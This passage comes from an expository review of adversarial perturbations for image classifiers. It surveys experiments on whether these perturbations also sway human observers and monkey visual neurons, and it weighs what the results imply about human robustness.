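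Adversarial training didn't help. A network with 45% robust accuracy on ordinary attacks kept its label as often as an undefended one. This makes sense because adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its answer when the image changes, but doesn't teach it when its answer should change.

Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, these images don't count as errors. Under the error-region definition, they count only if the correct label for an unrecognisable picture is "none of these". If the original label is correct instead, the network is right and people are wrong, which implies that the image still shows a horse that people missed. That is unlikely, because the attack put the evidence for "horse" there to suit one particular network. With the largest changes, a second network with a different design recognised only 48.5% of the images. On larger photographs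 from ImageNet, the share that a second network recognised fell to about 1% and then to zero as the changes grew.

### Distance as people see it

Part of the problem is that L2 and the other norms are poor measures of how different two pictures look. Shifting a fine checkerboard of single black and white pixels sideways by one pixel flips every value. In a 224 × 224 image, that is an L2 distance of 388, the largest possible, yet the image looks the same. A natural remedy is to measure distance by what people can tell apart.

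In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov defines a distance between images based on which ones a viewer can't tell apart. Two images are doppelgängers if a viewer, at a given time, can't tell that they are different. The distance between any two images depends on the number of steps, d, in the shortest chain between them in which each image is a doppelgänger of the next. The distance is d/(1 + d), so doppelgängers are 1/2 apart, images two steps apart are at 2/3, and images that no chain connects are at 1. Doppelgängers are adversarial if a classifier labels them differently. In one of Kamberov's examples, a standard network labels a picture of a cat "Persian" and labels a copy "tabby", though most people can't tell the two pictures apart.

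Chains matter because two inputs can each look the same as a third but different from each other. Suppose people can't tell two brightness levels apart if they differ by less than 2%. Levels of 100 and 200 look completely different, but a chain of 36 steps connects them, each too small to see. A classifier that labels 100 "dark" and 200 "bright" must switch somewhere along the chain, so it gives different labels to two levels that look the same. Kamberov proves more generally that if chains connect all possible inputs, every classifier that uses two or more labels has adversarial doppelgängers. He calls such classification problems "not well defined".

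It seems that any digital photograph can be turned into any other by a series of changes, each too small to see, such as moving a single colour value by one step out of 255. The inevitability result then covers people as well. If a person labels every image and a computer stores one answer for each, as in Dai and Gifford's thought experiment, then somewhere between the dogs and the cats there are two pictures that the person can't tell apart but has labelled differently. Elsayed and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in saying that an invisible change could never alter a person's answer, since it can when the picture is already on the border.

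The argument from human vision depends on how common such borderline pictures are. Kamberov's framework measures this as the share of inputs that have at least one doppelgänger with a different label. An attack that uses only invisible changes can succeed on at most that share of images. The share is presumably very small for a person looking at ordinary photographs, since few photographs of dogs are one invisible change away from looking like something else. But the limit applies only to changes that people can't see, and most of the attacks that researchers have tried on people are visible.

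## Experiments that show people perturbations made for machines

Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so experimenters have shown people perturbations made for neural networks. These experiments can reveal weaknesses that people share with networks, but not weaknesses that only people have.

### A photograph seen for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made the first perturbations designed to fool people, which they described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), an early version of their paper on time-limited viewers. They relied on an earlier finding that an image that fools five networks at once will very probably fool a sixth, so they could treat a human viewer as another network that the attacker can't look inside.

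The researchers attacked ten networks of six different designs, all trained on ImageNet. They designed the attack to raise the geometric mean of the probabilities that the networks gave to the target label. That mean stays low if one network gives the label a very low probability, so the attack favoured perturbations that worked on all ten. Each step changed each colour value by 2 levels, and the total change was limited to 32 levels in the main trials and 40 in one set of control trials. The researchers kept only altered pictures that fooled all ten networks for the main trials, and at least seven for that control set.

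They placed a simulated retina in front of each network to blur pictures increasingly towards the edges. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so without this layer the attack might use much of the allowed perturbation on patterns that no viewer could see. They based the amount of blur on measurements of macaque monkeys and the viewing distance of 61 cm.

The pictures came in three groups: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Few people can name specific breeds such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever, so the researchers added up each network's probabilities for all the breeds into a single figure for "dog". They removed photographs with large lawns because nearly all of those showed dogs, and viewers could have guessed the answer from the grass. They also compressed the brightness of every picture into the range from 40 to 215 to leave room for the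 perturbation. A change of 32 is 18% of that range, and viewers could easily notice it.

Each trial started with a cross in the middle of the screen. The picture then appeared for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions). Ten random high-contrast patterns followed, each shown for 20 ms, to interrupt the viewer's processing of the picture. The viewer had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Thirty-eight people each completed between 140 and 950 trials.

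The researchers showed the pictures only briefly for two reasons. Given enough time, people label almost every picture correctly, so a small effect wouldn't show up in their accuracy. A brief glimpse also leaves little time for feedback between brain areas, so a person's vision should work more like the networks, which pass information in only one direction.

Later work casts some doubt on the comparison with one-way networks, though not on the point about accuracy. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (2026) showed people photographs for 8.3 to 267 ms and gave them only 800 ms to answer, to suppress later processing as far as possible. If the differences arise early, as the title states, hurrying people doesn't make them see as a one-way network does.

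### What the controls rule out

Elsayed and colleagues compared people's answers on four kinds of picture.

| Picture | Perturbation | Is the right answer on a button? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | Yes |
| Adversarial | Towards the other class in the group, up to 32 levels | Yes |
| Flipped | The same perturbation turned upside down | Yes |
| Neither answer right | Another object, perturbed towards one of the two classes, up to 40 levels | No |

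The pictures with flipped perturbations are a control, because any perturbation of this size makes a picture harder to read and so leads hurried viewers to make more mistakes. An upside-down perturbation has the same size, colours and texture, but it no longer lines up with the photograph, which removes nearly all of its effect on networks. If people do worse on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones, the amount of added clutter can't be the reason.

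But the flipped pictures don't show whether the perturbation steered people towards its target. With two buttons, someone who can't make out the dog may press "cat" because it is the only other choice. The trials in which neither answer was right avoid this problem. A viewer might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog", and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". If the perturbation only made the aeroplane harder to see, viewers would choose "dog" half the time on average.

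People chose the class the attack had targeted, such as "dog", significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was strongest in the spider and snake group and weakest in the vegetable group. People also answered fastest in the former and slowest in the latter, which Elsayed and colleagues take as a sign that viewers were more confident when the perturbation worked better.

The next table gives the results for trials with a right answer. The researchers hadn't used either of the two networks in it to make the perturbations. The figures show how often each network gave the target label.

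| Group | People less accurate on adversarial than on clean pictures | People less accurate on adversarial than on flipped pictures | Networks, adversarial | Networks, flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cats and dogs | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 | 87% and 89% | 1.3% and 1.5% |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 85% and 87% | 0% and 0.5% |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 | 57% and 74% | 0% and 0% |

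Averaged over all trials, people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones. The difference was highly significant for the pets and vegetables groups (p < 0.001) and borderline for the spiders and snakes group (p = 0.05). The spiders and snakes group may have had the weakest result here because it had the fewest people, though its result was the strongest in the trials without a right answer.

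The counts of people are less convincing than the averages. If flipping the perturbation made no difference to people, about half of them would still do worse on the adversarial pictures by chance. Splits at least as uneven as 23 of 32 would then occur about 2% of the time, but those at least as uneven as 16 of 24 would occur 15% of the time, and as 22 of 35 about 17%. Counting people is not a sensitive test, because it ignores how much worse each person did. Still, the effect was far from universal, since roughly a third of the people in each group did no worse on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones.

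The effect was also much smaller in people than in networks. Veerabadran and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment and estimated that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones. One of the two test networks classified 93% of the flipped cats and dogs correctly but 8.7% of the adversarial ones, a difference of 84 points.

Elsayed and colleagues had much weaker evidence about longer viewing. They report that the true class of most pictures was still obvious on a longer look, and they emailed a survey to 13 of the participants after the experiment. For one altered spider, four of the six people who had seen it briefly had answered "snake", compared with one of four for the clean version. Samples this small can show that a picture doesn't fool nearly everyone who has time to look, but they can't rule out a rise in errors of a few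 percentage points, which is about the size of the effect in hurried viewers.

### Removing the time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues, who include most of the original researchers, describe three weaknesses of the 2018 experiment. Viewers who saw something other than a cat or a dog had no way to say so. A change of 32 levels is larger than attacks on networks usually need. The perturbation might also cover the parts of the picture that distinguish a dog from a cat, while the flipped version would cover other parts.

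The flipped pictures can't rule out this last possibility, because flipping moves the perturbation to a different place. The worry is realistic, because Elsayed and colleagues noticed that some of their perturbations broke up the edges of the object. They also saw perturbations sharpen edges, change textures, and alter dark areas, where a small difference in brightness is easier to see.

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. Participants mislabelled 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the control pictures. The researchers concede that some of the original effect may come from hidden detail.

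The 4.6-point gap is within the 4 to 9 points found for hurried viewers, so extra time doesn't clearly remove the effect. This fits the worry that the perturbation hides detail, because looking longer doesn't bring back an ear it has covered. It would also fit a perturbation that makes a dog look more like a cat. The 8.9% error rate on control pictures is surprisingly high for telling cats from dogs, and probably includes some careless clicks, as online experiments often do. But careless clicks should be equally common on both kinds of picture, so they don't explain the gap.

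The trials in which neither answer was right are the best evidence in the 2018 experiment that people and networks respond to some of the same features. Detail hidden by the perturbation can't easily explain their results, because obscuring an aeroplane gives viewers no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". But these trials used the largest perturbations, and the viewers saw each picture only briefly.

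### Which omelette looks more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues designed their main experiments to work with small perturbations and unlimited viewing time. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The copies stayed on the screen until the person answered. Because both came from the same photograph, its real content couldn't favour either one.

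The largest change to any colour value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The participants worked at home on screens of different sizes, so the researchers designed perturbations that keep working when someone rotates, shrinks or shifts the picture. A full session had 104 trials, including eight with an obvious answer, such as unaltered pictures of a cat and a dog side by side. The session ended early for anyone who failed too many of these eight.

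They ran three versions, each testing four classes or pairs of classes. The table uses cats as the example. The fourth column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices exceeded 50%, averaged over the four sizes of change.

| The two copies | Question | People | Excess over 50% | Possible objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3–5 points | One copy may just be sharper |
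| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5–7 points | One copy may look more distorted |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks, which is more truck-like? | 389 | 5–7 points | The question is strange |

The objection about distortion was partly right. In a separate check, people did find the adversarial copy more distorted than the mirrored one, but the researchers found that people didn't base their choices on this.

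The version with two targets avoids both problems. Suppose someone always picks the sharper copy. If that copy was perturbed towards "cat", they will match the prediction when asked about cats and miss it when asked about trucks, so they will score 50% on average. People scored above 50%, which means their choices depended on the question.

In this version, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials with changes of 2 levels. The effect is small but very unlikely to be luck. If the four sizes were equally common, the 389 people gave about 9,300 answers at each size, so chance would rarely move the result more than one percentage point from 50%. All three versions showed a reliable effect with 2-level changes.

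In the same test, a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations chose as predicted on 85.3% of trials. If the perturbation decided some answers and the rest were coin flips, it would have decided about 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's. Some of the difference comes from people who weren't paying attention, but Veerabadran and colleagues regard this as a minor factor.

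Participants usually felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), two members of the team, explain in their summary, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that neither picture looks anything like a cat and that viewers still see the original object clearly. They compare the result with other experiments in which weak signals influence people's choices without their awareness.

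Choosing the more cat-like of two omelette pictures is different from mistaking an omelette for a cat. In the paired test, a slight resemblance to a cat can decide the answer because the two pictures are otherwise almost identical. For someone to call an omelette a cat, that resemblance would have to outweigh everything in the picture that looks like an omelette.

A standard model of perceptual choice illustrates the difference. Suppose the perturbation makes one copy more cat-like by an amount s, and people's comparisons of the two copies contain random error with a standard deviation of τ. They then choose the more cat-like copy with probability Φ(s/τ), where Φ is again the share of the bell curve below a given value. If they choose it 52% of the time, s is only 0.05τ. Now suppose random error of the same size makes a viewer call an unaltered omelette a cat once in 1,000 looks. A shift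 of 0.05τ would raise the rate to about 1.2 in 1,000.

When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people one adversarial picture at a time and asked what it was, people made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels.

### Which perturbations affect people

Veerabadran and colleagues also checked whether the pictures that most affected a network were the ones that most affected people. The two effects were correlated in all three versions, but only weakly (between 0.13 and 0.29), so a network's response is a poor guide to which particular pictures will sway people.

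Adding the simulated retina did not clearly increase the perturbations' effect on people, so perturbations can have some influence without it.

The type of network may matter more. Most of the networks in these studies are convolutional, but some newer ones use self-attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part directly. Perturbations from the two types swayed people by similar amounts when tested separately (51.5% and 52.5%). When the researchers showed the two side by side, with changes of up to 16 levels, people chose the self-attention version as the more cat-like on roughly 60% of trials.

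The perturbations from self-attention networks contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects. People tended to choose the copy with the stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They doubt that this shared sensitivity comes mainly from structural similarities between networks and the brain, since self-attention networks resemble the visual system less than convolutional ones do.

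### Guessing the machine's answer

Another group of experiments used pictures that researchers had made purely to fool machines. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. They ran eight experiments with about 1,800 people in total.

Four of the experiments used 48 abstract patterns that a network called AlexNet confidently labels as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob it labels a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random label from the other pictures, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them picked it more often than chance. People still did better than chance when the alternative was the network's second-ranked label, which for the blob was "pretzel".

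For most of the experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the share of answers that matched the machine's.

| Pictures and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
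| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static: match a label to one of eight pictures | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
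| Photographs with a small patch of noise in a corner: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures give very different results when there are many labels. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, someone who guesses at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that people guessing at random would score 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures.

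Agreement also varied a lot between patterns. One pattern that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and people agreed with that label. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 patterns. Across all 48, the network's label was on average only the ninth or tenth most popular choice.

### How much depends on the alternatives

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features such as colour to rule out labels. For example, one pattern that the network calls a volcano contains a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is a sensible guess if the other choices are random objects, but the colour no longer helps if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also show a bright orange curve.

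They tested this with ten of the patterns, four labels for each, and 100 people in each condition. When the other three labels were chosen at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When those labels shared a visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The network gave its label a probability above 99%, even though there were 1,000 possible labels.

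This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the researchers picked the alternatives by hand to be tempting. Agreement would presumably fall between the two figures if the alternatives were chosen less deliberately. Still, the result shows that the patterns narrow people's choices to a group of similar-looking objects, whereas the network outputs a single label.

The choice of pictures mattered just as much. Each label had several patterns that fooled the network equally well, but agreement was far above chance for the patterns that other people had judged most like the labelled object and below chance for those judged least like it.

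For some types of picture, agreement between people and networks disappeared. Dujmović and colleagues started from random static and altered it until a network was more than 99% sure that it showed a particular object. Two hundred people then saw sets of three pictures and tried to pick the one that matched a label, but they did no better than chance on any picture. People had done better with Zhou and Firestone's static, but Dujmović and colleagues noticed that those pictures often contained a small object-like shape near the centre.

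Zhou and Firestone suggested that people would find meaning in adversarial pictures as long as the noise was visible, the picture fooled different systems, and those systems recognised objects as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternative labels were random, and slightly below chance when they were tempting. Several of the ten networks, including AlexNet, are much less accurate than people, so this doesn't fully test the suggestion, but it does show that a picture can fool many networks and still mean little to a person.

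More recent networks haven't closed this gap. Reznik and colleagues showed people pictures on which adversarially trained networks disagree, and an individual's answer matched the majority answer of the other viewers about 86% of the time. People evidently saw something definite in these pictures, and it often differed from the networks' labels.

None of these guessing experiments shows people making the machine's mistake. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A network cannot make this distinction because it must choose a label from its list, and people in the experiments had to do the same. Even when asked "What is this?", they had to choose from 48 labels and could not answer "an orange blob".

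### Influence without mistakes

The two teams disagree mostly about how much agreement between people and networks counts as similarity. Both found that people do better than chance on many of these pictures. Dujmović and colleagues showed that people can often do this just by noticing a colour or a shape, so it is weak evidence that people and networks recognise objects in the same way. The paired photographs are better evidence of a shared sensitivity, because the changes can be tiny and people's choices depended on the question they were asked.

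Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture that a network calls a gibbon, because the change to the picture is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The paired tests don't cover changes that small, but their 2-level changes are within the 1% limit of the crocodile conjecture. A person asked which looks more like a crocodile, bananas that a network calls a crocodile or bananas that it calls a power drill, might therefore pick the first slightly more than half the time. They would still see bananas in both, which is all that the conjecture claims.

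In these experiments, people with time to look rarely made clear mistakes. It took changes of 32 levels to raise the error rate on cats and dogs by 4.6 points, and hidden detail may account for some of the extra errors. The main exception is the very small CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label, though whether people were wrong about those depends on what counts as a mistake.

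These results show that perturbations that fool networks can also affect human vision. They don't refute the narrower form of premise 3, since a slight preference between two pictures of an omelette doesn't make anyone wrong about what either picture shows. But nearly all the perturbations came from ordinary networks, whose responses only weakly predict which pictures affect people. An attacker with a better model of human vision might be able to do much more with perturbations of the same size.

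## Stronger attacks on people and the limits of the tests

Experiments that borrow perturbations from networks can show that people are vulnerable, but they can't put an upper limit on how vulnerable, because attackers can't compute gradients for people as they can for networks. When a borrowed perturbation doesn't change people's answers, people may be robust, or a different perturbation might have worked.

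In principle, an attacker could estimate the missing gradient by brightening one colour value slightly, asking the person again, and repeating this for every other value. For a 224 × 224 picture, each step would take 150,528 questions, or about 42 hours at one question per second. Gaziv and colleagues used up to 2,000 steps in the attacks on their networks, and that many steps with a person would take more than nine years. Even then the attack wouldn't work, because the effect of one value is far smaller than the random variation in a person's answers.

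Better search methods need fewer queries. Reznik and colleagues made their pictures without gradients, by adjusting 130 settings of an image generator. Each search tried at most 11,000 pictures, which a patient person could look at. But the search relied on exact probabilities from the networks, whereas a person gives a single answer that may differ the next time. The search also doesn't keep the picture close to a given photograph. Experimenters have therefore used stand-ins for people, and their results depend heavily on how well the stand-in matches human vision.

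### Adversarially trained networks as guides

Gaziv and colleagues had three reasons to expect adversarially trained networks to be better stand-ins for human vision than ordinary networks. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce patterns that look meaningful to people. These networks' internal responses to ordinary photographs are also closer than those of ordinary networks to the responses of neurons in primate visual areas. Finally, in earlier recordings from a monkey, neurons were about as sensitive to small perturbations as single units in adversarially trained networks.

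The researchers compared four versions of ResNet-50 as guides, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. They used each guide to make targeted perturbations of animal photographs and disruptive ones, which only lower the network's confidence in the right category.

They then tested the pictures online on 119 people. Each picture appeared for 200 ms, followed by a blank grey screen instead of the distracting patterns used in 2018. Nine buttons (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) then appeared in random positions, and people could take as long as they liked to choose. A few trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, which let the researchers estimate how often each person answered carelessly and correct for it.

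The best guide was the network trained with a limit of 3. With disruptive perturbations of L2 length 30, people no longer chose the original category about 90% of the time. The table gives the results for targeted perturbations with the same budget, where guessing would give 11%.

| Starting picture | How the researchers changed it | Answers that named the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | Guided by the adversarially trained network | 60% |
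| Other photographs of the same categories | Same | 51% |
| Pictures from the internet and social media | Same | 55% |
| Static | Same | 70% |
| ImageNet photographs | Blended with a photograph of the target category | No more than for unaltered pictures |
| ImageNet photographs | Guided by the ordinary network | No targeted effect |

The figure for static is less impressive than it looks because static contains no animal to compete with the target, people had to pick one of nine animals, and for some targets the resulting picture wasn't convincing.

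Smaller perturbations also had some effect. The share of answers naming the target first rose above 10% at an L2 length of about 9, equivalent to changing every colour value by 6 steps out of 255. The guide's training mattered too. The network trained with a limit of 1 was a worse guide, and the one trained with a limit of 10 needed larger changes to disrupt people's answers. The best of these four networks may not be the best possible guide.

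Gaziv and colleagues tried the same pictures on a network closely related to the guide network, which makes this a gray-box attack. People needed perturbations about twice as large as the network did for the same rate of disruption. This comparison probably overstates how much harder people are to disrupt, because a perturbation made for one network should work better on a closely related network than on a brain.

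The results barely changed when viewing times varied from 100 to 800 ms, so the effect doesn't depend on hurrying people, though the one in the 2018 experiment may have.

### Whether people were wrong about the altered pictures

An L2 length of 30 is a large change to an image. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) cite pictures by Tramèr and colleagues to argue that above a length of about 20, anyone can change people's answers by pasting in a new object, without using a model of vision. If the guided perturbation has in effect drawn a cat, people who answer "cat" are right rather than fooled.

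Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's answers stay stable under random changes of up to the same size. This is good evidence that the pattern of a change matters, not just its size. It doesn't answer the objection, though, because random noise wouldn't turn a picture of a goldfinch into a picture of a pineapple.

The blended pictures are a better comparison. An L2 length of 30 is 23% of the typical distance between two photographs, so these pictures contained a bit less than a quarter of a real photograph of the target category, and they had no effect. Guided perturbations of the same length were far more effective. But blending wastes most of the change on the background. A change of the same length confined to one place could replace about 5% of the picture, a patch 52 pixels wide, with part of an unrelated photograph, or a larger patch if the colours were similar. A test with pasted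 objects of the same L2 length would show how much the guide network adds to ordinary photo editing.

An effect that persists after 800 ms of viewing is stronger evidence that people's answers are unstable, but weaker evidence that the answers are mistakes. People who had longer to look still saw the new animal, and if the correct answer is what an unhurried viewer sees, the picture now shows that animal.

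At least for a budget of 30, these experiments contradict premise 3 in the form needed against theorems that predict only a change of label, because most of the photographs tested had a nearby picture that people label differently. We don't yet know whether the new labels are errors. The experiments also don't yet refute the crocodile conjecture, because its 1% limit allows an L2 length of at most 3.9, less than half the length at which the targeted effect first passed 10%.

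In very small pictures, much smaller changes can raise the same doubt about content. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that processes each picture at several resolutions. The pictures were small photographs in 100 classes, and the attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps. Successful attacks "not infrequently" changed what people saw in a similar way. This was an informal observation, but it agrees with what labellers found on CIFAR-10 in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

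### Single neurons in a monkey

Recordings from monkeys get around part of the access problem, because electrodes measure what the visual system does before the animal gives any answer. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that the brain uses to recognise objects. For each site, they defined its sensitivity to perturbations of size ε as

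s(ε) = (1/σ) × the average over photographs x of the largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, where δ has an L2 length of at most ε.

Here r is the site's firing rate and σ is the standard deviation of that rate across ordinary photographs. A sensitivity of 1 means a perturbation can typically change the site's firing rate by as much as the rate usually varies between photographs.

To find the largest change, they started with an adversarially trained network and added an output for each site. They used it to design perturbations, showed the pictures to the monkey for 100 ms each, retrained the network on the responses, and repeated this over six days. For perturbations of length 1, the changes in firing rate grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, while the training data grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000. The changes presumably grew because the model improved, not because the monkey became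 more vulnerable, so the paper treats its final figures as lower bounds. For the same reason, the effects measured in people are lower bounds too.

The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the usual belief that biological vision is more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks, even though the researchers could attack those units directly and had to attack the neurons through a model.

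Each site responds more strongly to some categories of picture than to others. A perturbation with an average length of 4 made a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to pictures from its preferred ones. At a length of 10, such pictures drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like members of the preferred categories.

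This doesn't mean the monkey saw something else. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues asked people whether two briefly shown pictures were identical. When the pictures differed only by a perturbation of length 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The monkey's neurons responded to perturbations of that size, so if human neurons are similar, activity in this area can apparently change without the viewer noticing a difference. Each perturbation also targeted a single site, and recognition presumably depends on many.

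The paper calls this an apparent paradox. It suggests that object recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that something may correct the errors, either across the whole population of neurons or in a later brain area.

### Steering groups of neurons

If recognition depends on many neurons together, an attacker would need to steer a group of them. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried this in three monkeys, with about ten recording sites at a time. On the first day, they recorded responses to ordinary photographs and fitted an adversarially trained network to them. Overnight, they designed perturbations meant to push the group's activity in a chosen direction without otherwise changing it, and they tested the pictures the next day.

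On average, activity moved in the chosen direction by 2.7 standard deviations of its normal variation. About 4 standard deviations cover nearly the full natural range. The intended change was 2.6 times as large as the side effects. In one demonstration, the researchers chose eleven activity patterns that spelled "MIT" when charted side by side, and the letters were recognisable in the recorded activity. The perturbations were nearly invisible.

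The researchers didn't test what the monkeys perceived, and they suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to the same perception. They controlled about ten sites in an area with roughly ten million neurons. Even so, the experiment is the strongest evidence so far that a network can serve as a precise guide to a brain.

Two of its computer simulations are relevant to attacks on people. In the first, the researchers looked for a single perturbation that would work on any picture, and the model predicted that it would have no net effect. An attacker would therefore have to design a new perturbation for each picture. In the second, they replaced the monkey with units from their own model, so the model of vision was correct by construction and errors could come only from the last step, matching it to the recorded sites. The ratio of intended effects to side effects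 was still five times lower than predicted. An attacker with a nearly perfect model of human vision could thus fall far short of the most damaging perturbation.

### From monkey neurons to human answers

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) connected recordings of this kind to what people report seeing. They fitted a network to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey, then altered photographs of human faces so that the modelled neurons would respond as they do to monkey faces. People looked at each picture for at least a second and decided whether it showed a human or a monkey.

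With the largest changes, people answered "monkey" up to 64% of the time. The rate never exceeded 14% with blurring, noise or other untargeted damage of the same size. Perturbations designed to fool 14 ordinary networks at once, the approach used in the 2018 experiment, had almost no effect. So a model fitted to a monkey's neurons was a much better guide to human perception than a group of networks not fitted to any brain.

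The changes were large, though, averaging about 28 steps out of 255 per pixel, and only four or five people judged each picture. The neuron model helped only with the hardest task. Blending in a real human face worked best for turning monkey faces into human ones and for turning cloudy random patterns into faces.

Yuan and colleagues also estimated how large a change had to be to succeed half the time, and found that the threshold was more than 100 times lower for networks than for people. They measured size by the *squared* change per pixel, which makes the ratio much larger than it would be in ordinary L2 length. For altered human faces, the thresholds were 750 for people and 2.1 for networks, which is a ratio of 19 in L2 length. For monkey faces, the L2 ratio is 11. They add that their ratio is probably too high, since it is much easier to find the best perturbation for a network. The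 networks also had no adversarial training.

### Robust networks as imperfect models of people

If adversarially trained networks categorised pictures exactly as people do, attacks guided by them would come close to direct attacks on people. The November 2026 experiment by Reznik and colleagues, which used pictures on which such networks disagree, shows that the networks are far from doing so. Even when all ten viewers of a picture agreed, the networks used to make the pictures matched their answer only 45% to 55% of the time. When viewers said they were certain, the networks did no better than chance, whereas the majority answer of the other viewers was right about 93% of the time.

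Among 17 other adversarially trained networks, the researchers found no sign that the more robust ones agreed with people more often.

This is compatible with the 90% and 60% figures from 2023. A network can share enough of people's sensitivities to be a useful guide near ordinary photographs and still have different category boundaries. Adversarial training only shapes a network's behavior close to its training pictures, and the 2026 pictures came from an image generator that was not restricted to that range. Using these networks as guides therefore probably misses some perturbations that would work on people and produces others that don't.

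In the same experiment, each of the four networks matched people's answers 65% to 72% of the time on pictures made with the other networks, compared with about half the time on pictures made with itself. A network's oddest behaviour mostly appeared only on pictures made to target that network. Nobody has targeted a person in this way. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual people may have weaknesses of their own, which stay hidden because experimenters can't target one person's visual system directly.

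Some researchers have started to fit their models to people's answers instead. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) trained a model on people's answers to the question "Is this picture a digit?" and used it to guide a generator of handwritten digits that lie on a network's border between two categories, such as 3 and 5. The researchers collected 123,000 judgements from 246 people on nearly 20,000 of these pictures, and people often disagreed about them. The study shows that experimenters can collect enough answers to train a model of human judgement and then use it to design pictures. Because the pictures are new and ambiguous, rather than clear digits with small changes, they don't show that a clearly written 3 has an adversarial example nearby.

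### Why people might be harder to fool

People and monkey neurons withstand perturbations roughly 10 to 20 times as large as ordinary networks do. People withstand perturbations about twice as large as adversarially trained networks do, though some of that gap probably comes from imperfect transfer. Single neurons show no such gap. Engineers have therefore already reproduced most of the robustness that separates people from ordinary networks, at least for small changes. The brain may achieve it differently, and Gaziv and colleagues say they don't claim that adversarial training is how people become robust.

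**Feedback connections.** According to Elsayed and colleagues, the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones, whereas the networks in the 2018 experiment had no feedback connections. They suggested that feedback helps people resist adversarial examples when they have more time to look, but didn't test this. If feedback corrected this kind of error, one might expect the 2023 perturbations to lose their effect at longer viewing times, but they didn't. Feedback probably had time to work even at 100 ms, because the brain can keep processing a picture after it disappears if no mask follows. It evidently didn't protect people from those perturbations, but it could still protect them from the smaller and less meaningful ones that fool ordinary networks.

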